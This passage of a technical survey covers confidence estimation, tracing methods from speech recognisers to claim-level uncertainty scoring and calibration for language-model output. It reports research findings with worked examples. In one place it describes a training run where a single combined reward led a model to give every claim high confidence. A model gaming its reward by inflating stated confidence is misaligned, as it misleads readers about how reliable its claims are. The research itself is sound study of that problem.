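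Evidence about a concept can also come from sources other than the scores of its own words. Guillevic, Gandrabur and Normandin (2002), in *Robust semantic confidence scoring*, trained a small neural network to separate correct concepts from incorrect ones and tested it on 40,000 utterances. Using only word scores, it rejected 46% of the incorrect concepts while accepting 95% of the correct ones. Adding features that measure how well the recogniser's competing interpretations agree raised that rejection rate to 71%. These features resemble the share of samples that support a claim, since both measure agreement in meaning across alternative outputs.

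Related concepts in the same request can also raise confidence in each other. *Exploiting semantic relations for a Spoken Language Understanding application* (Kobus, Damnati and colleagues, 2006) uses a map of related concepts that France Télécom had for a telephone banking service. "Level" and "Nikkei" are related on this map, so each makes the other more likely to be correct. For requests with several concepts, using the relations alone to predict which concepts were correct reduced cross-entropy, a standard penalty for bad probabilities, by 3.9%. Acoustic scores alone reduced it by 8.2%, and the two together by 11.8%. The combined reduction is close to the sum of the separate ones, which suggests that the two kinds of evidence are largely independent.

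This check is much weaker for generated text. A recogniser that mishears one word is unlikely to mishear another in a way that fits, but a language model chooses every word to fit what it has already written. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that gave a historical figure the wrong profession and then made up a whole biography consistent with that mistake.

### Finding the claims and their tokens

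Generated text comes with no list of slots, so a program has to find the claims and then the tokens behind each one. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for this. A language model splits the text into short claims. In response to a second prompt containing one claim and the original sentence, the model lists the words in the sentence that help establish the claim. A program then looks up the probabilities of those words and combines them into a score.

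For example, one model wrote about the singer Madonna, "She was born on August 16, 1958, in Bay City, Michigan". This sentence makes one claim about her birth date and another about her birthplace, and the words "She was born" are part of both.

Splitting text into claims often stops too early. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that somebody "was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan". If the year is right and the city is wrong, the claim is false, but its score mixes the evidence for both. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) deals with this by running the splitting step again on every claim from the first pass.

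Scoring whole sentences works less well than splitting them into claims and scoring each claim. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were right, but only 46% of the sentences were entirely right. The best AUROC was 80 for claims and 68 for sentences.

Some sentences contain nothing to check. Bouchard and colleagues used a language model to separate objective claims from subjective ones, and scored only the objective ones. *AGSC* (2026) uses an entailment model to compare each sentence with other sampled answers. If the answers mostly support or mostly contradict the sentence, AGSC scores it whole. If they mostly do neither, AGSC splits the sentence when the average probabilities of support and contradiction are far apart, and skips it as irrelevant when they are close. This saves computation, but it could skip a fact that the other answers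 never mention.

When Fadeeva and colleagues mapped claims back to tokens, about 5% of the claims from one model they tested had no match, because the language model doing the matching declined to answer or listed words that were not in the text. They left those claims out. Token probabilities can also mislead when the match succeeds. For example, the claim "Madonna was born in Bay City" takes its subject from the word "She", and the probability of "She" is almost no evidence of whether the model has the right person.

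### Claim-conditioned probability

The product of a claim's token probabilities also reflects uncertainty that has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which fact to mention next (the year someone graduated or the subject they studied), about wording ("art" or "painting"), and about the fact itself (which year they graduated). Their method, claim-conditioned probability, is designed to keep only the third kind.

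For each word in the claim, the method takes the ten most probable alternatives at that position and puts each one in place of the original. An entailment model then compares the two versions. An alternative that entails the original has the same meaning. One that contradicts it gives a different value for the same kind of fact. One that does neither would have started a different claim, so the method ignores it. The score for a word is

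CCP(word) = Σ P(alternatives that entail) / Σ P(alternatives that entail or contradict)

where the original word counts among those that entail. Function words such as "in" always get 1. The product over the words of the claim is the claim's score, and Fadeeva and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get an uncertainty.

Here is the running example with invented probabilities, treating the year as one word.

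| Word | Probability | Alternatives | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | 0.90 | "It" 0.10 (neither) | 1.00 |
| opened | 0.60 | "was" 0.30, "spans" 0.10 (neither) | 1.00 |
| in | 0.95 | function word | 1.00 |
| 1937 | 0.45 | "1933" 0.15 (contradicts), "May" 0.25, "California" 0.15 (neither) | 0.75 |

The plain product is 0.23. The claim-conditioned probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75, because only the uncertainty between 1937 and 1933 affects the claim. This comparison serves the same purpose as Chang's slot, but the entailment model identifies which words could fill the slot at each position, so a developer doesn't have to list them beforehand.

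Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 100 famous people. The table gives the AUROC for English text, with an automatic check against Wikipedia to decide which claims were true.

| Model | Claim-conditioned probability | Product of probabilities | Highest token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 66 | 59 | 60 |
| Vicuna 13B | 66 | 60 | 60 |
| Jais 13B | 71 | 64 | 63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58 | 54 | 53 |

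The gains are consistent, but the scores are modest. On 100 claims that people had checked by hand, the method scored 78 and the automatic Wikipedia checker scored 72. That sample is too small to show that a model's own probabilities work better than an automatic check against Wikipedia.

Giving function words a score of 1 improved performance by 3 points. Showing the entailment model the whole sentence so far, instead of only the words that belong to the claim, lowered performance by 7 points, because the two versions being compared then looked so alike that the model labelled too many pairs as entailment. Multiplying the word scores did slightly better than averaging them or taking the minimum.

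Individual scores could be far off. The true claim that Werner Heisenberg was appointed director of the Max Planck Institute got an uncertainty of 1.0, higher than the 0.82 for the false claim that Marie Stopes died on 20 October 1958 (she died on 2 October). Fadeeva and colleagues did not examine calibration. Like any score taken from a claim's own tokens, claim-conditioned probability can also miss errors inherited from earlier text.

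Another approach from 2024, by Duan and colleagues, weights each token by its relevance, meaning how much the meaning of the text changes when that token is removed. Suppose the relevance weights in the bridge sentence are 0.20 for the name, 0.15 for "opened", 0.05 for "in" and 0.60 for "1937". The weighted geometric mean is

0.90^0.20 × 0.60^0.15 × 0.95^0.05 × 0.45^0.60 ≈ 0.56

compared with 0.69 if all four count equally. The score moves towards the probability of the year, as it should. But the 0.45 still includes the model's hesitation between giving a year and giving a place, which claim-conditioned probability removes.

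Both methods now serve mostly as baselines for newer ones. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 9,359 claims in four languages from 16 models. Claim-conditioned probability had the best AUROC overall, and relevance weighting did worse. The paper's own method came second but did better where false alarms matter most. Among the fifth of false claims that were easiest to flag, its average precision was 78%, meaning roughly that share of its warnings were right, compared with 69% for claim-conditioned probability.

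Their method replaces the entailment model with counts from Wikipedia. If a model completing "$1," splits its probability between "699" and "499", the two tokens typically have the same neighbours in Wikipedia, so they are probably rival values. "An" and "the" have different neighbours, so a split between them is harmless. The uncertainty is high only when the model splits its probability between rivals. Computing it on an ordinary processor took 5.6% of the time needed to generate the text. Claim-conditioned probability took 46% on a graphics processor for similar accuracy, though Fadeeva and colleagues had measured only 8% for it with different hardware and a single model.

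### Claims in a fixed format

Having the model state its claims in a fixed format avoids much of the trouble with splitting and matching. In *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions by first writing their evidence as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Akira Kurosawa, year of first Academy Award, 1951). Each triplet is a claim whose tokens are already known. The main test used 1,000 Japanese questions that each needed two or three facts.

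They compared several ways of scoring a triplet. The table gives the average gap between the score and the true success rate.

| Model | Mean token probability | Share of ten samples | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.095 | 0.172 | 0.297 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not available | 0.190 | 0.316 |
| Phi-4 | not available | 0.107 | 0.508 |

For GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model, the order of the first two methods reversed, with gaps of 0.140 for token probabilities and 0.096 for samples. Ishii and colleagues therefore prefer samples as more dependable, though samples were not the best for every model.

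Triplet scores can also help detect a correct answer that rests on a false claim. Asked whether Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first, the model correctly answered Kurosawa but dated his first award to 1980. To find such cases, Ishii and colleagues used the lowest score among the triplets. This gave an AUROC of 74, 69 and 84 for the three models in the table, compared with 59, 53 and 65 for the confidence in the answer itself.

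Among 90 false triplets that had appeared in all ten samples, 49% had a number or date close to the right one, such as 1873 for 1871, and in 38% the model had confused similar names.

### Asking about each claim separately

Fan and colleagues tried to catch errors a model makes to stay consistent with its own text. They took each claim out of its context, had the model write up to three questions about it, and then had it answer each question three times in a new session. In the case of the wrong profession, the sampled biographies were all alike, but the model answered inconsistently when asked only about the profession.

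The answers yield two scores. The first is the entropy of the answers' tokens, which applies the token methods to short answers instead of a long text. The second, which the same model estimates, is how much the answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. Fan and colleagues use the second score to adjust the share of samples that support the claim. The table gives the average AUROC over six models, except for claim-conditioned probability, where the average is over the five that provide token probabilities.

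| Method | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | 65 | 53 |
| Token entropy of the short answers | 71 | 60 |
| Share of supporting samples | 83 | 72 |
| Share of samples, adjusted for contradictions | 86 | 74 |

This result is compatible with that of Bouchard and colleagues, who found that questions about single claims worked poorly. In both studies, scores from the answers alone performed much worse than the share of supporting samples. The questions helped only when combined with that share, adding 2 to 3 points. They also take a lot of computation. For GPT-4o's 235 biographies, the method produced 4,759 claims, 10,433 questions and 31,299 answers.

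Bouchard and colleagues found that questions about whole sentences mostly worked better than questions about single claims. For example, a sentence that lists all of Katherine Ryan's professions allows a question with one complete answer. Splitting text into single claims therefore makes it easier to locate an error but harder to ask a good question about each claim.

### Slots written in advance and claims found afterwards

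Chang's system defined in advance which items mattered and which words could fill them. That made the scores easy to interpret, and a developer could choose a cut-off for each slot. But the system could handle only a narrow range of requests, and it would reject or misunderstand anything outside its grammar.

Claims found after the text is written can be about any subject, but another model determines what counts as a claim. If that model misses a sentence, it gets no score, so the reader isn't warned about it. There is also no list of possible values, so the alternatives have to come from the probabilities or samples of the model that wrote the text.

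Triplets are a compromise in which the developer fixes the form of the claim but leaves its content open. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) goes further. It trains a model to reason about a question, list separately checkable claims with a confidence for each, and only then write the answer from the list. Nobody has to extract the claims from the answer, because the model has already listed them. However, the answer could still add something that wasn't on the list. The method also relies on the model's stated confidence, which was poorly calibrated in the tests of Ishii and colleagues, though the training is meant to correct that.

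### From claims to a whole response

A reader may also want one score for the whole response, and how to combine the claim scores depends on what that score should mean. Suppose a biography has 25 claims, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.9. As with tokens, the average is the expected share that are right, so about 22 or 23 of the claims should be correct. If errors were independent, the chance that all 25 are right would be 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. The real figure is probably higher, because errors in one text tend to occur together.

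Bouchard and colleagues compared claim scores with the share of true claims in each response. The plain average of the scores worked best overall, as expected, because that share is itself an average. Using the lowest claim score instead reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. Ishii and colleagues tested whether any piece of evidence was wrong, and the minimum did slightly better than the mean on that task. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's history may care more about the worst claim than about the average one.

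In their work on confidence scores for speech recognition, Hazen and colleagues counted an utterance as correct if the right transcript was among the recogniser's top four, or if at least two-thirds of the words in its best transcript were right. Their score therefore estimated whether an utterance was worth interpreting, and they set the cut-off so that 98% of the correct ones passed. A score for a language model's whole response could similarly pick out answers that are mostly invented, such as a biography of someone the model has almost no information about. Scores for individual claims could then be used to find errors in the remaining answers.

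The reliability of the surrounding text can also help in scoring a word or claim. Hazen and colleagues used the utterance score as one input to each word's confidence, because they reasoned that a word is less trustworthy in a poorly recognized utterance. When the model's separate answers contradict a claim, Fan and colleagues also lower the confidence scores of later claims in the same response, with a smaller reduction for more distant claims. This step raised the average AUROC on biographies from 84.9 to 85.6 across the four models they tested.

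## Correcting scores with held-out data

Suppose a system gives 200 claims a score of 0.9, and a fact-checker finds that 140 of them are true. The next claim with that score should get a confidence of about 0.7. Speech researchers corrected their word scores this way, using recordings held out from the recogniser's training. A recogniser makes fewer mistakes on speech it was trained on, so scores from that speech would make it look too reliable.

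### Why word posteriors run high

Word posteriors are too high partly because the recogniser keeps only some of the possible transcripts, as with the ten for "I'm doing fine". The acoustic model also exaggerates the differences between transcripts, because it multiplies the probabilities of the recording's frames as if each frame were independent evidence, even though neighbouring frames are nearly the same sound. Suppose "dirty" fits each frame 1.2 times as well as "thirty". Over 30 frames, its advantage grows to 1.2³⁰, or about 237 to 1. If those frames contain only three independent pieces of evidence, the advantage should be 1.2³, or about 1.7 to 1.

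Recognisers had long compensated by multiplying the log score of the language model by a constant, the language model weight. In the Switchboard system of Mangu and colleagues this was 12. For choosing the best transcript, multiplying the language model's score by 12 is the same as dividing the acoustic score by 12, because only the order matters. For posteriors the overall scale matters too. The group tuned it on separate conversations, and the best setting left the language model's score alone and divided the acoustic one:

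log P(W | X) = log P(W) + (1/12) × log p(X | W) − C

C is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The full formula also shares each word's probability among its listed pronunciations, so that words with several pronunciations don't count more than once. Mangu and colleagues took the result as evidence that the language model's probabilities were about right and the acoustic ones were exaggerated.

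In an invented example, a speech recogniser must choose between "thirty" and "dirty". The language model scores "thirty" higher by 1.5 on the log scale, and the acoustic model scores "dirty" higher by 6.

| Scale | Lead of "thirty" | Posterior of "thirty" |
|---|---|---|
| Language model × 12, acoustic × 1 | 12 × 1.5 − 6 = 12 | 0.999994 |
| Language model × 1, acoustic ÷ 12 | 1.5 − 6/12 = 1 | 0.73 |

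"Thirty" wins either way, but only the second posterior leaves room for doubt.

The scale can also change which word has the highest total when the recogniser adds up the probabilities of many transcripts. In the ten transcripts of "I'm doing fine", "DOING" had a total of 0.49 and "DO" had 0.29. Multiplying the log scores by 4 raises each probability to the fourth power. "I DO INSIDE" then dominates the sum, and "DO" gets more than twice the total of "DOING".

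Language models have the same control, called temperature. The softmax divides every logit by a constant T before turning the logits into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Dividing the recogniser's combined log score by 12 is the same as using a temperature of 12. With two options, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so odds of 99 to 1 (a probability of 0.99) become about 10 to 1 (a probability of about 0.91).

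### Maps from a score to a chance of being right

Flattening a distribution makes scores less extreme, but they may still not match the share of correct items. A calibration map converts each score into a success rate estimated from held-out examples. The common maps start from the log-odds of the score, s = log(score / (1 − score)).

| Map | Corrected log-odds or probability | What the examples determine |
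|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | log-odds = s / T | One number |
| Platt scaling | log-odds = a × s + b | Two numbers |
| Histogram binning | Share correct among examples in the same score range | One number per range |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase that never falls as the score rises | The height and place of each step |

Evermann and Woodland used a decision tree to correct their word posteriors in 2000. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to each word, such as whether its posterior is above 0.8. The word's corrected score is the share of held-out words with the same test results that were correct.

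Temperature scaling cannot move a score from above one half to below it, because dividing log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows the consequence in eleven small models that stated their confidence on two tasks. Gemma3-1B, a very small Google model, was highly confident but mostly wrong on the ARC question set. Temperature scaling reduced its average gap between confidence and success rate only from 0.687 to 0.262, about what remains when every confidence is 0.5 and about a quarter of the answers are right. Platt scaling reduced the gap to 0.030, because the constant b can move all the scores below one half.

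*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found the same weakness. Histogram binning and isotonic regression gave average gaps within 0.01 to 0.02 of Platt scaling's, while temperature scaling gave gaps up to 0.19 larger.

Staircase maps also merge different confidence levels. In the tests on small models, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct levels to 5.3, and sometimes to one. A system that passes doubtful answers to a person then has very few cut-offs to choose from. Platt scaling kept every level distinct.

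A map that only rises cannot improve discrimination, because it keeps the order of the scores, and a staircase also creates ties.

The simpler maps need few labels. Ma and colleagues found that correcting the average probability of the answer tokens with just 50 checked maths answers improved it greatly. If 80% of answers are right, the success rate measured on 50 of them has a standard error of about 0.06. Splitting those 50 into five score ranges of ten raises the standard error in each range to about 0.13, so a map with many steps needs far more examples. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used 1,000 difficult factual questions even to fit a single number, the temperature, and ran its experiments on another 1,000.

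### Combining several kinds of evidence

To improve discrimination, an estimator needs evidence that the original score lacks. Gillick, Ito and Young (1997), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation*, combined five predictors of whether a word was correct with logistic regression, which is Platt scaling with more inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅x₅

The predictors were the word's length, its language model score, how far its sound fell short of the best possible match, the share of the 100 best transcripts that contained it in the right place, and how many alternatives the recogniser was considering at that moment. The fitting procedure chose the a and b that gave the highest probability to the actual outcomes on held-out words.

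They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the true outcome for each word, right or wrong. On Switchboard, giving every word the same confidence scored 0.526, and using the five predictors scored 0.585. On sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*, the score rose from 0.688 to 0.766. Average confidence for each speaker also correlated with how well the recogniser did on that speaker, at between 0.82 and 0.89.

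In the same year, Weintraub and colleagues used a neural network with 13 inputs. Labelling words as right or wrong from their overall success rate alone gave the wrong label 48.9% of the time on Switchboard. The network cut this error rate to 27.7%, and its probabilities stayed close to the true success rates across the whole range. The best single input, the word's posterior from the list of transcripts, gave an error rate of 31.4% on its own.

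The experiments also showed that the acoustic scores largely carried the same information. Each was far better alone than the language model's score, which was nearly useless, with 46.2% wrong decisions. Yet removing the language model's score from the network raised the error more than removing any one acoustic score. Removing the posterior raised it the most, to 29.6%.

Hazen and colleagues built the word scores for their weather service from ten features in two steps. They computed a weighted sum of the features, r, then fitted one bell curve to the sums of correct words and another to those of incorrect words. The score is the log of the odds that the word is correct:

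c = log [ p(r | correct) × P(correct) / (p(r | incorrect) × P(incorrect)) ] − t

Suppose that 88% of words are correct, and that at a given r the curve for correct words has a height of 0.1 and the curve for incorrect words has a height of 0.4. The odds that a word with that r is correct are 0.88 × 0.1 to 0.12 × 0.4, or about 1.8 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.65. The constant t shifts the scale so that the system rejects any word that scores below zero, as it did "Paris" at −0.03.

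| Basis for accepting or rejecting a word | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Accept every word | 12.1% |
| Average acoustic score | 11.7% |
| Utterance score | 11.2% |
| Share of the ten best transcripts that agree on the word | 10.8% |
| All ten features | 9.4% |

Used alone, five of the ten features did no better than accepting every word. In all three studies, the strongest single predictor measured how much the recogniser's alternatives agreed, so an estimator for claims would probably benefit from including the share of samples that support the claim as an input.

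### Estimators for end-to-end recognisers

End-to-end recognisers write tokens, which makes it harder to label their output as right or wrong. If the reference transcript splits "morning" into "morn" and "ing", and the recogniser writes "mor" and "ning", a token-by-token comparison marks both tokens as wrong although the word is right. An estimator trained on such labels learns from correct output marked as wrong.

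*Learning Word-Level Confidence for Subword End-to-End ASR* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that produces one confidence score at the last token of each word and is trained on whether the whole word was correct. The network takes as input the audio, the features of the word's earlier tokens, and up to eight alternative transcripts. The paper evaluates the scores with normalised cross-entropy, which is 0 for a constant score and 1 for perfect confidence.

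| Confidence score | Voice searches | Rare place names |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's own probabilities | 0.241 | 0.286 |
| Earlier estimator trained on tokens | 0.269 | 0.360 |
| Estimator trained on words | 0.367 | 0.389 |
| The same with eight transcripts | 0.425 | 0.416 |

The scores were good enough for choosing between two recognisers. The recogniser on the phone got 5.2% of the words wrong on voice searches and 17.9% on sentences with rare names. A larger one on a server got 6.4% and 9.7% wrong. Qiu and colleagues sent every utterance with an average confidence below 0.85 to the server. This left 87% of the voice searches on the phone but only 53% of the rare-name sentences, and the combined error rates were 5.2% and 9.6%, as good as the better recogniser on each set.

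Another method retrains a recogniser to check transcripts. *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025) replaces Whisper's last layer, which normally scores the next token, with one that outputs a single number. The network takes in the audio and a finished transcript, returns a confidence for each word, and needs no features from the recogniser that wrote the transcript. On transcripts from one company's commercial recogniser, with no further training, the large version had an AUROC of 93.8, against 86.2 for the company's own confidence scores.

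Jia and Van hamme used a small estimator, with about 400 parameters. Its inputs are the word's score, the number of tokens in the word, the worst rank among those tokens, and the total scores of the words before and after it. On clean audiobooks, the estimator cut the average gap between confidence and success rate from 1.67 to 0.35 percentage points, and the gap in the worst group of words from 17.91 to 8.17. But its AUROC was 89.9, lower than the 93.1 for the average token probability.

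By itself, the low average gap is weak evidence that the scores are useful here. Removing the word's own score from the inputs left the average gap at 0.35 but lowered the AUROC to 60.5. Nearly all the words in clean audiobooks are recognized correctly, so an almost constant high score is well calibrated on average. The gap in the worst group is a harder test.

### Speech unlike the training recordings

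Aggarwal and colleagues trained all their estimators on Common Voice and tested them on eight other datasets, three of them in other languages. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the eight.

| Confidence score | Common Voice | Eight other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the word | 86.2 | 75.2 |
| Estimator of the kind built by Qiu and colleagues | 88.4 | 74.6 |
| Whisper-tiny, retrained | 89.7 | 80.1 |
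| Whisper-large, retrained | 94.4 | 86.9 |

The specially built estimator beat the recogniser's own probabilities on familiar speech but ranked words less accurately on five of the eight other collections. The retrained versions of Whisper generalised better to unfamiliar speech, probably because Whisper had already learned from 680,000 hours of varied recordings, while the other estimator was trained from scratch.

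Jia and Van hamme use the same recogniser in every row of their Common Voice results, so the results show how much of the loss comes from the training data.

| Score for words in Common Voice | Average gap | Worst gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 23.84 | 47.21 | 79.2 |
| Estimator trained on audiobooks | 18.62 | 32.78 | 77.8 |
| Estimator trained on Common Voice | 2.27 | 12.15 | 89.1 |

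The estimator trained on audiobooks helped only a little, but the same tiny network worked well after training on 20,000 utterances like those it was tested on. Jia and Van hamme attribute the weak result to a shift in the recogniser's scores, which no longer mean what they meant on the training recordings. They also warn that an estimator needs retraining for each new language.

### Labels for claims

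An estimator for claims needs the same ingredients, but its labels are harder to get. A program can label thousands of words by aligning a recogniser's output with a transcript, whereas somebody has to check whether each claim is true.

| Study | What it fitted | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | A map for one score | 50 answers brought most of the visible gain |
| Hazen and colleagues | Weights for ten features | 2,506 utterances |
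| Gillick and colleagues | Weights for five predictors | 5,509 to 17,911 words |
| Weintraub and colleagues | A network with 13 inputs | About 20,500 words |

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used about 25,000 labelled samples to train probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's hidden states, the long lists of numbers the network computes at each token before it produces logits. The simplest probe is a logistic regression like that of Gillick and colleagues, but with thousands of inputs instead of five. The probes score each entity, such as a name or a date, in a long answer as the model generates the text.

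Labelling on this scale depends on another language model. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes data that Claude 4 Sonnet labelled by picking out the entities, searching the web for evidence and marking each entity as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information.

A probe trained this way learns to predict the labeller's verdict, so the labeller's errors carry over into its confidence. Suppose the labeller is wrong about one claim in ten, whether the claim is true or false. In a group of claims that are 95% true, it will mark 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, as true. A probe perfectly calibrated to these labels would give the claims a confidence of 0.86. The third label, for claims without enough evidence, causes another problem. Treating these claims as false lowers the probe's confidence in obscure facts, and leaving them out means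 the probe never learns from them.

A simple correction may be enough for scores taken from a language model's outputs. Abbasli and colleagues apply temperature or Platt scaling to the score of each claim, so that a corrected score of 0.85 should mean a 15% risk of error. They also report how each method changes the average gap between the probability of a whole short answer and the true success rate.

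| Model and questions | No correction | Temperature | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.386 | 0.154 | 0.363 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.232 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.118 | 0.366 |

Platt scaling made GPT-4o's scores worse on both sets. This should not happen with enough examples similar to the test questions, since Platt scaling becomes temperature scaling when b is zero. The parameters were fitted on held-out training questions, which may have been too few or too unlike the test questions. The gap on trivia was also 0.232 for GPT-4, which again suggests that the problem is the fit and not either model.

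### Asking the model for its confidence

Developers can also ask a model to state how confident it is. This works without access to token probabilities, but in the earlier comparison on evidence triplets, stated confidence was much worse calibrated than scores from token probabilities or samples. It could still be a useful input to an estimator if it contains information that the other scores lack.

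In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for such information inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model answered trivia questions, then chose a confidence category for each answer. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break just after the answer explained 38.0%.

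Further experiments suggest that the model computes its confidence as it finishes the answer, before being asked to state it. When the group copied the hidden state at the line break after the answer from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The group also blocked the position where the model states its confidence from drawing directly on the question and answer. With a short prompt, this changed about 10% of the stated values, no more than a control did, while blocking that position from the line break changed about 21%.

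Even with this extra information, stated confidence had a lower AUROC than the average log probability of the answer tokens (71 versus 75). A slightly weaker signal that is largely separate is still worth adding to an estimator, just as the language model's score was worth adding to the network of Weintraub and colleagues.

Comparisons like this also depend on how researchers measure each score. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and recomputed the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. They tested five open models on four question sets.

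| Score | Average value | Average gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | – | 0.433 | 70.2 |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.149 | 0.309 | 56.8 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 75.7 |

Stated confidence ranks answers better than the scores in the second row but worse than those in the third, so a study could find it better or worse depending on which scores it used for comparison. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Asking only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, removed the advantage of stated confidence.

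The wording of an answer also affects the model's stated confidence. Kim and Kang put ready-made answers into the model's reply and had it state only the probability. On trivia questions, the standard form of a correct answer got 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form of the same answer. Correct answers got only 0.056 more than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs the wrong answer got more. A model's own wrong answers also got slightly more confidence than wrong answers from other models. When a reader pastes a claim into a chatbot and asks how sure it is, the stated confidence is therefore likely to be only a weak indication of whether the claim is true.

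Training can improve stated confidence. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, a model lists its claims with a confidence for each, and an automatic checker compares the claims with retrieved evidence. A language model then changes only the confidences that disagree with the checker, and the model that made the claims is trained to prefer the revised version. A later stage rewards true claims but ignores the tokens that express confidence. Xin Liu and Lu Wang, who designed the method, separated the stages because a single reward for both goals led the model to give every claim high confidence.

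On a set of general factual prompts, the AUROC rose from 54.1 for the original model to 66.7, and the average gap fell from 0.162 to 0.136. On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the gap grew from 0.124 to 0.189. The AUROC also fell from 69.1 to 67.6, so the confidence scores were no better at separating true claims from false ones.

### Using a map on another topic or model

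Score scaling transferred fairly easily between kinds of speech. On telephone conversations, Mangu and colleagues had found the rule of dividing scores by the language model weight. They applied it to broadcast news with that recogniser's weight of 13, and the lattice method still reduced word errors without further tuning. Both recognisers wrongly treat neighbouring frames as independent, and the rule corrects for this.

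A fitted map depends on more than one fault in the scores. The weights Gillick and colleagues found differed widely between collections. Agreement among the 100 best transcripts had a weight of 1.8 in Spanish telephone calls and 4.9 in read newspaper text. Appearing in all 100 transcripts instead of half of them therefore multiplied a word's odds of being right by about 2.5 in the telephone calls and 12 in the newspaper text.

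For generated text, the maths results of Ma and colleagues show the difficulty most clearly. Llama-3.2-3B's whole-response score stayed near 0.90 on both standard and hard problems. A map fitted on the standard problems would turn 0.90 into about 0.78, which is 0.52 above the model's accuracy on the hard ones. Because the score is nearly the same on both sets, no map from that score alone can be accurate for both.

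Changing the prompt can reverse the direction of the correction needed. In Kim and Kang's experiments, token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question, but too high after the original prompt in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The average gap was the same size, but a map fitted under one prompt would push the scores the wrong way under the other. Kim and Kang confirm that such maps do not carry over between prompts, and advise fitting them under the prompt that the system will use.

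Probes are tied even more closely to one network, because the values in one model's hidden states don't correspond in any fixed way to those in another's. *Grounding Probes* (2026) partly avoids this problem by having one observer model read text that other models wrote, much as the retrained Whisper checked another company's transcripts. The probe therefore doesn't need access to the model that wrote the text. Changing the observer requires computing the new model's hidden states for the training texts, which takes under an hour on one graphics processor, and then fitting a new probe. The labels can be reused because they depend only on the texts.

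Where labels for a new topic are scarce, developers can give more weight to the old examples that most resemble it. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which audits such corrections for language models that grade other models' work, includes one version. It trains a classifier to tell new questions from old ones and weights each old example by

w(x) = ((1 − ρ) / ρ) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

where c(x) is the classifier's probability that question x belongs to the new topic, and ρ is the share of new questions in the classifier's training data. If ρ is one half, an old question with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with c = 0.2 gets 0.25.

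Uneven weights reduce the effective number of examples, which is (Σw)² / Σw². If 10 of 100 checked claims have a weight of 4 and the rest have 0.25, the 100 claims count as about 24. Weighting corrects only for a different mix of questions. It cannot help when the same score goes with a lower success rate on the new topic, as it did on the hard maths problems.

The audit also fits maps on 16 labelled examples from the new topic. A success rate measured on 16 claims has a standard error of up to 0.125, so a fall from 0.78 to 0.26 would be detectable, but a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 could easily go unnoticed.

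## Measuring confidence scores and their use to readers

Fitted scores still need testing on items that were not used to fit them, and the result depends heavily on the measure. Changing a single score can improve the result on one measure and make it much worse on another.

### Decisions at a cut-off

Many uses of a confidence score end in a decision to accept an item or reject it. The confidence error rate is the share of these decisions that are wrong at a cut-off t:

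confidence error rate = (wrong items scored above t + correct items scored below t) / all items

The baseline error rate is the rate from accepting every item, which equals the share of items that are wrong. Weintraub and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.5 because they assumed that both kinds of mistake were equally harmful. If believing a false claim does four times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the best cut-off is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. This rule works only with calibrated scores, meaning that claims scored 0.8 are true about 80% of the time.

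The baseline of accepting every item is hard to beat when nearly all the items are right. If 3% of words are wrong, this baseline has an error rate of 3% but finds none of the errors.

A detection-error trade-off curve avoids choosing one cut-off. It plots two rates against each other as t changes:

false acceptance rate = wrong items scored above t / all wrong items

false rejection rate = correct items scored below t / all correct items

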